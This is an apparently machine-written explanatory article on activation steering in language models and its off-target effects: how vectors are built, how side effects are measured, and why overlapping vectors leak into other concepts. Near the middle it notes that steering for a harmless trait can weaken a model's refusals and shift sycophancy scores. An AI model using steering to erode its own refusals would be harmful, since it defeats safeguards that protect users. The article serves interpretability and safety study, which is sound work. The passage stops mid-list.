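# Off-target effects of activation steering: why a vector meant for one concept can shift the readout of another

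## What does it mean to steer one concept and read another?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. While the model processes a text, a user adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers choose the vector to strengthen or weaken a target concept, such as politeness or refusal, in the output. Other concepts often change too, and these changes are called off-target effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that becomes more concise but also seems less expert. Whether an off-target effect has occurred depends a good deal on how researchers measure the other concept.

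### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers as sitting along a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. After any layer, the stream therefore holds, for each token, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is the activation, a vector with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to predict the next token.

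Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 14 stays in the sum at later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream also has no privileged basis. If we rotated the whole space and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the 37th coordinate of an activation to mean anything by itself.

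### Concepts as directions

Directions in the space are a better candidate. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, and that moving along a direction means having more or less of the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea to word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". A formal version appears in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

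h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + …

Here h(x) is the activation for text x, ρⱼ(x) is the degree to which the text has property j, and wⱼ is the direction for that property. In this model, steering raises one of the coefficients ρⱼ(x), and reading recovers the value of one from h(x).

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, but days of the week and months of the year are counterexamples because they lie on circles in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form covers only some concepts and is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. In one of their cases, the result depended heavily on how the feature was defined. Linear classifiers could recover the black and white stones of an Othello board from a small model's activations only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99%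 when researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours".

Even where the hypothesis holds, steering one concept may still affect others. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls disentanglement. Under this assumption, the directions for different concepts are orthogonal (at right angles), so a move along one has no component along another. According to the same paper, orthogonality is rarely perfect in practice.

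### Building a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made their vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it while the model processed a new prompt. Later work mostly replaces the single pair with averages over many texts, a construction known as difference of means:

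1. Collect texts that show the concept and comparable texts that do not.
2. Run the unmodified model on both sets and record the activation at one layer and one token position.
3. Average each set and subtract: v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it).
4. During generation, replace the activation h at that layer by h' = h + a·v, where a is the steering strength.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used this method for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B chat. For honesty, a training item might be the question of whether the sky is often blue, paired once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".

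The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose that activations had only two dimensions, the first tracking politeness and the second tracking length, and that the polite texts averaged (4, 2) and the blunt ones (1, 1). The steering vector is then (3, 1). Adding it once raises politeness by 3 but also raises length by 1, because the polite examples happened to be longer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that co-occur in the dataset can contaminate a vector in this way. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same samples with different prompt formats and found cosine similarities between them from 0.07 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A name like "the honesty vector" therefore refers to one vector from one dataset, one prompt format and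 one layer.

Steering strengths are not directly comparable between papers either. Ong and colleagues scale v to length one and multiply it by a constant for the layer, whereas Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, multiply it by the length of each activation they steer.

### Four readouts

The simplest readout of a second concept is **projection**, the inner product of the activation with that concept's own vector u. After steering it equals h·u + a(v·u), a change of a(v·u). This change does not depend on h, so at the steered layer it is the same for every prompt, and one can calculate it without generating any text. In the example above, with u = (0, 1) for length, the change is a. Projection measures the shift at that layer exactly, but it does not show what later layers do with it. A shift along u also does not always mean that the concept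 is now present. When Braun and colleagues projected activations onto the line between the means for examples with and without a behaviour, the two groups separated cleanly for behaviours that steered well and overlapped for those that steered badly.

**Trained probe.** A probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit to labelled activations. Its score, w·h plus a constant, moves under steering by a(v·w), the same arithmetic as before. What differs is the choice of w. A good detector gives little weight to directions in which examples of the same class already vary widely, even if the class means also differ there. Sadeghi and Becker made this trade-off adjustable with the family

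w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance within each class and I the identity matrix. A large λ gives back the difference of means, while a small one corrects strongly for the spread. In three models from different families, for truthfulness and for sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. Steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means, and the separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. These are closed-form directions, so the result may not carry over to every trained probe, but it is reason enough not to treat a probe as a gauge of behaviour.

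A probe can also respond to concepts other than the one it is meant to measure. If concepts are represented linearly, a score along w adds up contributions from every concept whose direction overlaps with w. Shi and colleagues call the unwanted contributions cross-talk. A caution probe's score may then rise because politeness rose, even though the model's caution coefficient is unchanged. They add that successful prediction shows only that a property is readable from the activations, since many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks. The probe's label may also be wrong. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), directions that researchers label as correctness or safety in question answering follow the model's own distribution over answers, and they match the named concept only to the extent that the labels agree with that distribution.

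**Token probabilities.** A third option is to read the concept from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The softmax function turns each token's score, its logit, into a probability by dividing the exponential of that logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Because all tokens share that sum, changing one logit changes every token's probability. For example, if there are only three tokens and each has a logit of 0, each has a probability of 0.333. Raising the first logit to 1 makes the exponentials 2.718, 1 and 1, which sum to 4.718. The first token's probability rises to 0.576, and the other two each fall to 0.212, losing more than a third of their probability although their logits have not changed. If one of those two tokens were the readout for a second concept, the softmax alone would produce an apparent off-target effect.

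Logit differences avoid the problem. In the example, the difference between the second and third logits stays at 0. Braun and colleagues measured the target concept itself this way, subtracting the logit of the answer that does not show the behaviour from the logit of the answer that does. Steering moved this difference the wrong way for about a third of all samples.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, illustrate a clean intervention with the prompt "He is my". Steering from male to female should shift probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. Ordinary steering often fails to do this. When they steered Gemma-3-4B toward third-person verb forms, the unrelated token "to" gained a large share of probability during the shift. This changes what the model would write, but it does not by itself show that the score for "to" rose,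 because "to" also gains probability when the scores of competing verbs fall.

The last readout is **a judge's rating** of the generated text. Ong and colleagues had a second language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate every reply on 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4 with a worked example for each level. They averaged the four grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, to capture shifts smaller than a whole grade. Of the four readouts, this is the closest to what a user would notice, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism. It can also detect a behaviour only if the prompt allows it to appear, so they used six sets of prompts, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones.

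The readout also depends on the judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely on the replies it re-rated (a rank correlation of 0.93). Agreement with human ratings was much weaker. One author scored 20 items for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, and the judge's ordering met the preset standard of agreement on only four behaviours. Two language models may well share a notion of "initiative" that differs from people's.

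### The cross-effect matrix

Steering many concepts in turn and measuring all of them each time gives the cross-effect matrix. Rows are steered concepts, columns are measured concepts, and the entry Mᵢⱼ is the change in concept j per unit of steering along concept i. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the other entries are the off-target effects. Ong and colleagues call the steered behaviour the "source" and the measured one the "target", the reverse of the usage above.

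For each table entry, they steered at five strengths and generated four replies at each strength for each of 96 prompts. They fitted a straight line to the judge's scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. Because some vectors are usable at much higher strengths than others, they multiplied each slope by the width of the vector's usable range. For example, if that range runs from −0.04 to +0.04 and the caution score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 across it, the slope is 5 and the reported effect is 0.4 points. The straight line is an approximation, but they found little curvature. They counted an entry as an effect only if it passed a significance test corrected for the thousands of entries in the table.

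Every concept gets a column, but a concept gets a row only if its vector demonstrably moves the concept itself. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviours met this condition. The definition doesn't require Mᵢⱼ to equal Mⱼᵢ.

The definition also depends on the readout. If the table contains projections onto the steering vectors at the steered layer, it is the Gram matrix, the table of those vectors' inner products, which is symmetric and involves no generated text. If it contains a judge's ratings instead, it describes the output after every later layer has acted, so the two tables can disagree even when both are correct.

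### Off-target effects and general damage

Almost any vector, if applied strongly enough, will reduce a model's output to repetition or nonsense. A judge would then score nearly every behaviour differently, and the matrix would fill with entries unrelated to the particular pair of concepts. Ong and colleagues guard against this by limiting each vector to strengths at which all sampled replies remain readable. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the unsteered model, may rise by at most 20%, and repetition must stay within a set limit.

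Sadeghi and Becker control for damage differently. They compare directions only when steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when the predictions are identical). This stops a direction from looking effective merely because it disturbs the model more. They point out that two directions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb a particular task by different amounts, and that one cannot tell from a single number which concept moved.

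AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, uses a judge to score concept presence, instruction following and fluency. Instruction following fell steadily as steering strength increased for every method tested. The benchmark doesn't explicitly test off-target concepts, so the only side effect it measures is loss of general ability.

The same distinction reconciles later findings with a 2023 report by Turner and colleagues that their method preserved performance on off-target tasks. They found that a wedding vector left GPT-2-XL's predictions on unrelated text about as good as before, and that steered models kept their general knowledge. These tests check for damage, so a model can pass both and still have become more compliant or less cautious.

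## How often does steering one concept change others, and by how much?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others, though most of the changes are small. Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant change in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, and a large part of those changes follows one shared pattern. Other studies disagree about how selective steering is. Some found off-target changes in most of what they measured, while in a study of image models, emotion vectors changed 47% of emotion judgements and only 2% of gender judgements. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured and how.

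### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong and colleagues' list of behaviours covers seven areas of use: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. It includes style (analogy use), working habits (making the smallest possible code change) and safety behaviours (refusal strictness). They fixed the list in advance and did not prune it to fit the results. They computed each vector as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at every token position, at one middle layer per model: layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 22 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

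The 96 prompts were split equally among six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Each vector was tested at five strengths, with four samples per prompt at each strength, which gave 1,920 replies per vector and about 128,000 per model. The effect sizes below are changes in the judge's score, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale, over a vector's whole usable range.

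| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant pairs | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Significant off-target effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90th percentile (points) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
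| Smallest detectable effect (points) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The usable range runs from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one. If the response is linear, a user who goes from the unsteered model to the positive end would see about half of each change. Half of the median significant effect is 0.10 to 0.13 points, which few people would notice in a single reply. The largest effects would be easier to notice. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points over the full range, and steering towards resolving a customer's problem raised the use of examples by 1.04.

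The median in the table covers only the pairs that passed the significance test. The design cannot reliably detect changes below about 0.1 points, so the typical change over all pairs must be smaller than that median, and a pair that failed the test may still interact weakly.

Noise is unlikely to explain most of the effects in the table. The correction for multiple tests should limit false positives to about one in twenty flagged pairs, or about 56 of the 1,124 in Gemma-3-4B. When Ong and colleagues recomputed the matrix on two separate halves of the prompts, the order of the entries was similar in both (rank correlations of 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86), and the largest effects almost always kept their sign. They also steered with random directions at 7.5 times the calibrated strength, which moved the judged scores by only about 0.007 points. This last control is limited because it covered only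 six entries of the matrix and used one random seed.

The effects are spread unevenly. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering harmful-intent detection changed nine. But the size of an effect depends more on the measured behaviour than on the steered one. The measured behaviour alone accounts for 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in absolute size in the three models, and the steered behaviour alone for 8%, 15% and 5%. Some behaviours shift under many vectors. Initiative or example generation is the measured behaviour in six of the nine strongest effects listed for Gemma-3-4B. Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast the direction of an effect from unsteered text. Direction is less regular than size and can reverse when the steered and measured behaviours swap places.

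### One axis from terse to elaborate

Each row of the cross-effect matrix is one vector's profile of changes, and different vectors can share a profile. Suppose one vector raises initiative by 0.6 and example use by 0.4, and lowers punchiness by 0.2. A second vector with effects of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 has the same profile at half strength, and a third with effects of −0.6, −0.4 and +0.2 has it in reverse. The nine off-target effects in these three rows all follow the same pattern.

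Ong and colleagues split the real matrices into independent patterns of this kind. In all three models, the strongest pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance. It runs from initiative, example generation and scaffolding (explaining the prerequisites before the main idea) to punchy copy and minimal answers. They interpret it as an axis from elaboration to terseness.

To estimate how many patterns carry comparable weight, they used the participation ratio,

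PR = (Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴,

where σₖ² is the variance that pattern k accounts for. Ten equal patterns give a value of 10, and a single pattern gives 1. If one pattern holds 64% of the variance and nine others hold 4% each, the squared shares sum to 0.64² + 9 × 0.04² = 0.424, and the ratio is 1/0.424, or about 2.4. The raw matrices come out close to that, at about 2.3. A few very sensitive behaviours could produce part of this concentration by themselves, so Ong and colleagues also rescaled every column to the same spread. The count then rose to between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled the entries.

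When a vector has 22 or 33 significant off-target effects, some of them therefore reflect the same change. An auditor can measure a few well-chosen behaviours and learn a good deal about the rest.

After Ong and colleagues subtracted the main pattern, 80–85% of the significant effects kept their sign, and in 43–50% of them more than half of the effect remained. These remainders are mostly small, with medians of 0.08, 0.14 and 0.13 points, close to the smallest change the design can detect. Safety behaviours lie mostly off the axis in the Gemma models, but in Qwen2.5-7B refusal strictness moves strongly with it. An audit that worked on one model could therefore miss safety changes in another.

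### Could reply length or the judge produce the axis?

Elaborate replies tend to be long. If the judge scored longer replies higher regardless of content, a vector that only lengthened replies would seem to raise initiative, scaffolding and many other behaviours. Ong and colleagues first tried to predict each entry from length alone, multiplying the steered vector's effect on length by the measured behaviour's sensitivity to length. These predictions accounted for 11%, 17% and 19% of the variance in the three models.

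They then used unsteered replies to estimate how each score depends on length, subtracted that effect from the steered replies' scores and rebuilt the matrix. The axis's share of the variance rose from 64% to 74%, from 56% to 71% and from 65% to 76%. It should have fallen if the judge's bias toward longer replies had created the axis.

Both results are evidence against the idea that the judge rewards length itself, but they do not separate length from elaboration. How strongly a vector drives the axis correlates at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changes the length of replies. A model that writes more has room for more examples and unrequested advice, and the judge is correct to report them. On this interpretation, many of the off-target effects are real but result from a single change in how much the model says.

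Some cross-effects may also come from overlap between the rubrics. The rubric for minimal answers rewards replies that stick to what the user asked, and the rubric for initiative rewards replies that go beyond it, so steering toward minimal answers lowers the initiative score almost by definition (−0.90 points in Gemma-3-4B). To test whether such overlap could produce the whole axis, Ong and colleagues scored unsteered replies on the same 67 behaviours. If the rubrics were near-duplicates, these scores would also have moved together, but the main pattern accounted for only 8.6–10% of the variance, and the participation ratio was 29 to 32. The comparison is imperfect because unsteered scores vary partly with the prompt, while the cross-effect matrix records changes on the same prompt.

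They also looked for pairs of behaviours that exclude each other by definition, identified as those where a high score on one almost always came with a low score on the other in unsteered text. Such pairs make up 12.8%, 11.9% and 17.0% of the significant effects among the validated behaviours, and slightly larger shares of all pairs, so contradictory rubrics do not inflate the count. This check would miss milder overlaps, such as the one between initiative and advice on what to do next.

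One Gemma judge scored all three matrices, so the agreement between models could reflect that judge's bias. Scores from a second judge, from the Qwen family, are better evidence, but they cover only part of the material. The axis is unlikely to be an accident of scoring. It is less certain how well the axis matches what people would notice, because the judge agreed only weakly with the human ratings on most behaviours.

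### Spillover on safety benchmarks

Most of these 67 behaviours concern how a model helps its user. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, instead used 17 existing datasets to cover seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgement. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered for harmfulness, hallucination and bias, and measured the change on every dataset outside the steered area. Their summary measure, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of those changes:

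Entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

If scores on four datasets change by +6, −6, 0 and 0 percentage points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 4.2, because squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling. Squaring also discards the direction of each change and turns random fluctuation into a positive number, so an entanglement of one or two points may mean very little.

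Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever area they steered. The social behaviours were sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations, all rated by a language model. The most affected area changed by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% throughout. These figures are averages over methods and datasets, but in individual results social behaviours degraded by as much as 76%.

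Reasoning tests, by contrast, use multiple-choice questions with right answers, so the type of test could explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the test of political views also uses fixed options, and those views shifted considerably. The direction of the political shift also differed between models. When Siu and colleagues steered against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, Gemma-2-2B moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B moved to the right.

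The size of the side effects, relative to steering's effect on the target, depended heavily on the target. The researchers divided effectiveness on the target by entanglement for each combination of method and model. For bias, 13 of 15 combinations had ratios between 1.4 and 8.7. For hallucination, 14 of 15 were below 1.2, and four of those, all in Gemma-2-2B, were negative because steering made hallucination worse. A difference of means gave some of the best ratios for bias and some of the worst for hallucination, so these results don't support a general ranking of methods by side effects. Two of the five methods also remove a direction from the activations instead of adding a vector, which makes the results harder to compare directly with the matrices of Ong and colleagues.

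### The same ability under different conditions

A side effect can go unnoticed because the test inputs don't trigger it. To address this problem, Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, test whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated skills (general specificity), abilities close to the target (control specificity), and those related abilities when the inputs change (robust specificity). According to their review of earlier work, most steering studies tested general specificity at most, and almost none tested robust specificity.

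One of Goyal and Daumé's two tasks was to make a model answer from a supplied text when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if the model learned that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship but the text names Duke, the steered model should answer "Duke". The control ability is answering correctly from memory when no text is supplied. For the robustness test, they supplied a text on the same topic that does not answer the question, such as a sentence about the 1996 champion.

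They compared five ways of steering on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples and 500 test questions. Steering raised the share of answers that followed the contradicting text by 8 to 27 percentage points. Accuracy without any text changed by between −7 and +5 points, and most of those changes were not significant. But with the irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. For example, one form of steering reduced Qwen-7B's accuracy on these questions from 25% to about 1%.

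Steering mostly preserved general abilities, except with some of the methods that train the vector. One of these methods lowered Llama-8B's score on a test of general knowledge by 27 points. All of these figures come from versions that included examples of the control ability in training or otherwise protected it, so the failure occurred despite an explicit attempt to preserve memory-based answers.

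It is debatable whether this counts as an off-target effect. The vector may accurately reflect its training examples by making the model rely more on whatever text it has. In that case, no second concept moved, and the researchers steered a broader concept ("trust the text") than they intended ("trust relevant text"). A user gets wrong answers either way, but the remedy would differ. If only one concept is involved, better examples might narrow the vector, but separating two vectors would not help.

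Steered models can behave normally on standard tests but fail elsewhere. This matters for safety because several studies cited by Ong and colleagues found that steering for a harmless trait can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Emotions rated by people and by models

Emotions are a useful test case because they are closely related and people can rate them directly. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a variant of Llama-3-8B towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, each at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. For each emotion, they took the average activation on Reddit comments labelled with that emotion and subtracted the average for the other categories. They added the resulting vectors at every layer. Each participant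 read the texts for one of 19 prompts and rated all six emotions separately from 0 to 7.

The target emotion rose in five of the six cases. Between no steering and the strongest setting, disgust went from 0.75 to 4.86, fear from 0.85 to 4.80, anger from 0.91 to 3.10 and sadness from 1.35 to 3.54. Joy rose from 2.57 to a peak of 4.63, then fell to 3.83. Surprise hardly changed, and the raters didn't agree much about it.

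Texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sad, and slightly more fearful. Steering towards disgust raised anger, and steering towards fear raised sadness. For most of the same texts, an automatic emotion classifier's scores for emotions other than the target stayed flat or fell. The exception was steering towards anger, which raised the classifier's disgust score from 0.2 to just above 0.5, more than it raised the anger score.

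Diallo and colleagues attribute the difference to how people perceive emotions, which often overlap. The scoring formats offer a simpler explanation for part of it. The classifier's scores, like token probabilities, add up to 1, so when disgust rises to 0.9, all the other scores together can be at most 0.1. This means two emotions can't both score high, even when both have become strong. The participants used six independent scales, so they could give a text high marks on several emotions.

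Human and classifier scores can agree on the target emotion but differ on the others. When disgust was the target, human and classifier scores for disgust correlated at 0.985 across steering strengths, but the two measures showed different side effects on other emotions.

Diallo and colleagues did not compare the human ratings with ratings of angry texts that people had written. Readers might find those texts disgusted and sad too, in which case the overlap would come from the emotion rather than the steering. The steered texts also started to become harder to understand at strengths of about 0.15 to 0.20, so damage to the text may have contributed to the ratings at higher strengths.

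The clearest example of selective steering comes from models that take both images and text. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, built vectors for the same six emotions in three such models. They added each vector at the positions where the model processes a photograph of a face, then recorded the log-probability of each emotion word. In Qwen3-VL, the log-probability of the injected emotion's word rose by 4.96 on average, while those of the other five fell by 1.43. Random directions of the same length, and directions orthogonal to the emotion vectors, had almost no effect.

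As with the classifier, the shared total may explain some or all of the competitors' fall. The gap between +4.96 and −1.43 shows that the vector raised its own emotion relative to the competitors, but an average over five competitors cannot show whether the anger vector raised disgust relative to the other four.

The comparison with gender avoids that problem, because gender is a separate question. Xing and colleagues found that steering changed the predicted emotion on 47% of images but the predicted gender on only 2%. In the same model, though, the emotion vectors also shifted judgements of how dangerous the person was. Anger and fear pushed the answer towards "dangerous", and happiness pushed it towards "safe".

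### Why some vectors look selective

How much a measured concept shifts seems to depend mostly on how closely it is related to the steered one. Gender and scientific reasoning, which have little to do with the steered concepts, barely moved. Danger, which people infer from an angry face, and example use, which is part of an elaborate answer, both moved a good deal. If so, the figure of 33–50% depends partly on the list of behaviours, and a list with more behaviours unrelated to how much a model says would probably give a lower figure.

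Counting changed answers can miss smaller shifts. If steering lowers a model's probability that a face is a woman's from 98% to 80%, the prediction stays the same and the shift is not counted. Emotions are often less clear-cut, so an equally large push may change the answer. The gap between 47% and 2% may therefore overstate how selective the vector is inside the model. Ong and colleagues used graded scores averaged over many replies, which pick up shifts of a tenth of a point.

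Gentler steering does not appear to explain the difference. Xing and colleagues scaled their vectors to half the average length of an activation at the steered layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the usable ranges in Ong and colleagues' study had upper limits of 0.3 to 0.8 times the average length, measured in a similar way. However, Xing and colleagues steered only the image positions, while Ong and colleagues steered every token of the prompt and the reply, which gives small changes more chances to accumulate in the text.

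How the vectors are built is not an obvious cause either, at least for emotions. Diallo and colleagues subtract the average of the other categories, and Xing and colleagues subtract the average of all six emotions. These methods are nearly the same apart from a scaling factor and an extra step in which Xing and colleagues remove directions common in neutral material. Yet one study found that negative emotions rise together, and the other found that competing emotions fall. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is not decisive, but the readouts differ in a way that would produce this contrast. Having people rate the image models' written descriptions on six independent scales would test this explanation directly.

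## How does overlap between steering vectors produce off-target effects?

The simplest explanation for off-target effects is geometric. If two steering vectors point partly in the same direction, adding one also adds some of the other. This does not explain why vectors for different concepts overlap. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which can produce far more overlap than others.

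### The leakage formula

Suppose a researcher has steering vectors for several concepts, each of length one, and writes them as the columns of a matrix V. To steer, she picks a strength for each vector and collects the strengths in a list w. The activation then changes from h to h + Vw. The projections onto the vectors were Vᵀh before steering and are Vᵀh + VᵀVw afterwards, so they change by

Δp = VᵀVw = Gw,

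where G = VᵀV is the Gram matrix, whose entries are cosine similarities because the vectors have length one. The researcher requests w but measures Gw. The two agree for every request only if all the off-diagonal entries of G are zero, in other words only if the vectors are orthogonal.

The leakage can be seen with two vectors in a plane, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their inner product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the rows of G are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). If a researcher requests one unit of A and none of B, the projection on A rises by 1 and the projection on B rises by 0.6. If she requests one unit of each, both projections rise by 1.6 instead of 1. With an inner product of −0.6, the same request would raise each by only 0.4.

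Increasing the steering strength increases both projections proportionally. Adding two units of A raises the projection onto A by 2 and the projection onto B by 1.2, while adding three units raises them by 3 and 1.8. The ratio stays at 0.6, so weaker steering reduces the side effect without making the vector more selective. The vector may still look more selective to a judge, because as the strength decreases, the change in B becomes too small to detect before the change in A does.

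When two vectors differ in length, the longer one can seem more selective just because it is longer. If v_B were twice as long, at (1.2, 1.6), its inner product with v_A would be 1.2, and the Gram matrix would still be symmetric. But adding one unit of A would move A's projection by 1 and B's by 1.2, while adding one unit of B would move B's projection by 4 and A's by 1.2, making B seem much more selective.

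### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose one vector lies along the first axis of a d-dimensional space and a second vector of length one points in a random direction. Their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine of about 0.016.

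Measured overlaps can be much larger. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built vectors for the Big Five, a standard scheme in psychology that describes personality by five traits. For each trait, they used 5,000 texts that score high on it and 5,000 that score low. They took a difference of means at each layer and combined the layers in a weighted average. The cosines between the resulting vectors were:

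| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

The cosine between extraversion and openness is more than 40 times the chance value. Of the ten pairs, only extraversion and conscientiousness have a cosine close to chance. Bhandari and colleagues do not say which of their five models the table describes, but this makes little difference to the comparison, since halving or doubling the number of dimensions would only change the chance value to 0.022 or 0.011.

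In a second measurement, on four named models, three directions accounted for 93–96% of the variance among the five trait vectors. Five orthogonal vectors of equal length would already give 75%, because five vectors differ from their average in at most four dimensions. The excess over 75% is also consistent with considerable overlap.

With the leakage formula, each row of the table predicts how steering one trait shifts the projections on the others. Steering by one unit of extraversion should raise the projection on openness by 0.68 and on agreeableness by 0.25, lower the projection on neuroticism by 0.46, and leave the one on conscientiousness almost unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues rated the steered replies only for the trait they were steering, so we can't use their ratings to confirm these predictions.

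The chance value is easy to exceed because it assumes that all directions are equally likely, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Cosines also depend on the coordinates used to compute them. Even so, values of 0.5 or more need a specific explanation.

### Contrast texts that differ in more than the target concept

One cause of overlap is the data, as in the earlier example where the polite texts were also longer. According to *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), the two sets of texts used to build a steering vector often differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing. If the datasets for two concepts share such a difference, their vectors share a component.

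We can estimate how large that component has to be from the cosine between the two vectors. Let v_A = a + c and v_B = b + c, where a and b are the parts specific to each concept, both of length one, and c is the shared difference. If the three parts are orthogonal, the cosine between v_A and v_B is |c|²/(1 + |c|²). A shared part half as long as each specific part gives a cosine of 0.2, and one of equal length gives 0.5. For the cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness, the shared part would have to be about one and a half times as long as each specific part. A difference in overall tone might produce a shared part that long, but a slight imbalance in text length could not plausibly do so.

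The obvious remedy is to match the texts more closely. Wang and colleagues did this for single words, with a format borrowed from the game Hangman. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they asked the model to guess a word from each of two lists of clues. Both lists included clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", while the other clues fit only one, such as "teller" or "bonds". They generated 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words and discarded those that gave away the answer, differed in length by more than two tokens or failed other checks, which left about 130.

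In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 for moving sentences towards the target word where that word fitted, and 0.18 on unrelated sentences. They raised perplexity on the unrelated sentences by 0.08. A vector made from the model's input embeddings for the same words steered less well (0.43) and raised that perplexity by 1.42. These results are encouraging, but the two kinds of vector differ in more than whether their texts were matched, and perplexity measures general damage. A direct test would be to build vectors for the same two concepts from matched and from unmatched texts, and check whether matching lowers the cosine between them.

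### Splitting one vector into several concepts

If contrast texts mix concepts, it should be possible to recover some of them from the vector. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tried this in four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of replies with the concept and thousands without it, and record the activation for every token of each reply.
2. Match each activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second, and subtract. Matching tends to cancel what belongs to the token itself and leaves the difference in context.
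3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that rebuilds each input by adding up a few vectors from a fixed list. Here the list had 16 vectors, and each input used about four of them, never with a negative weight.
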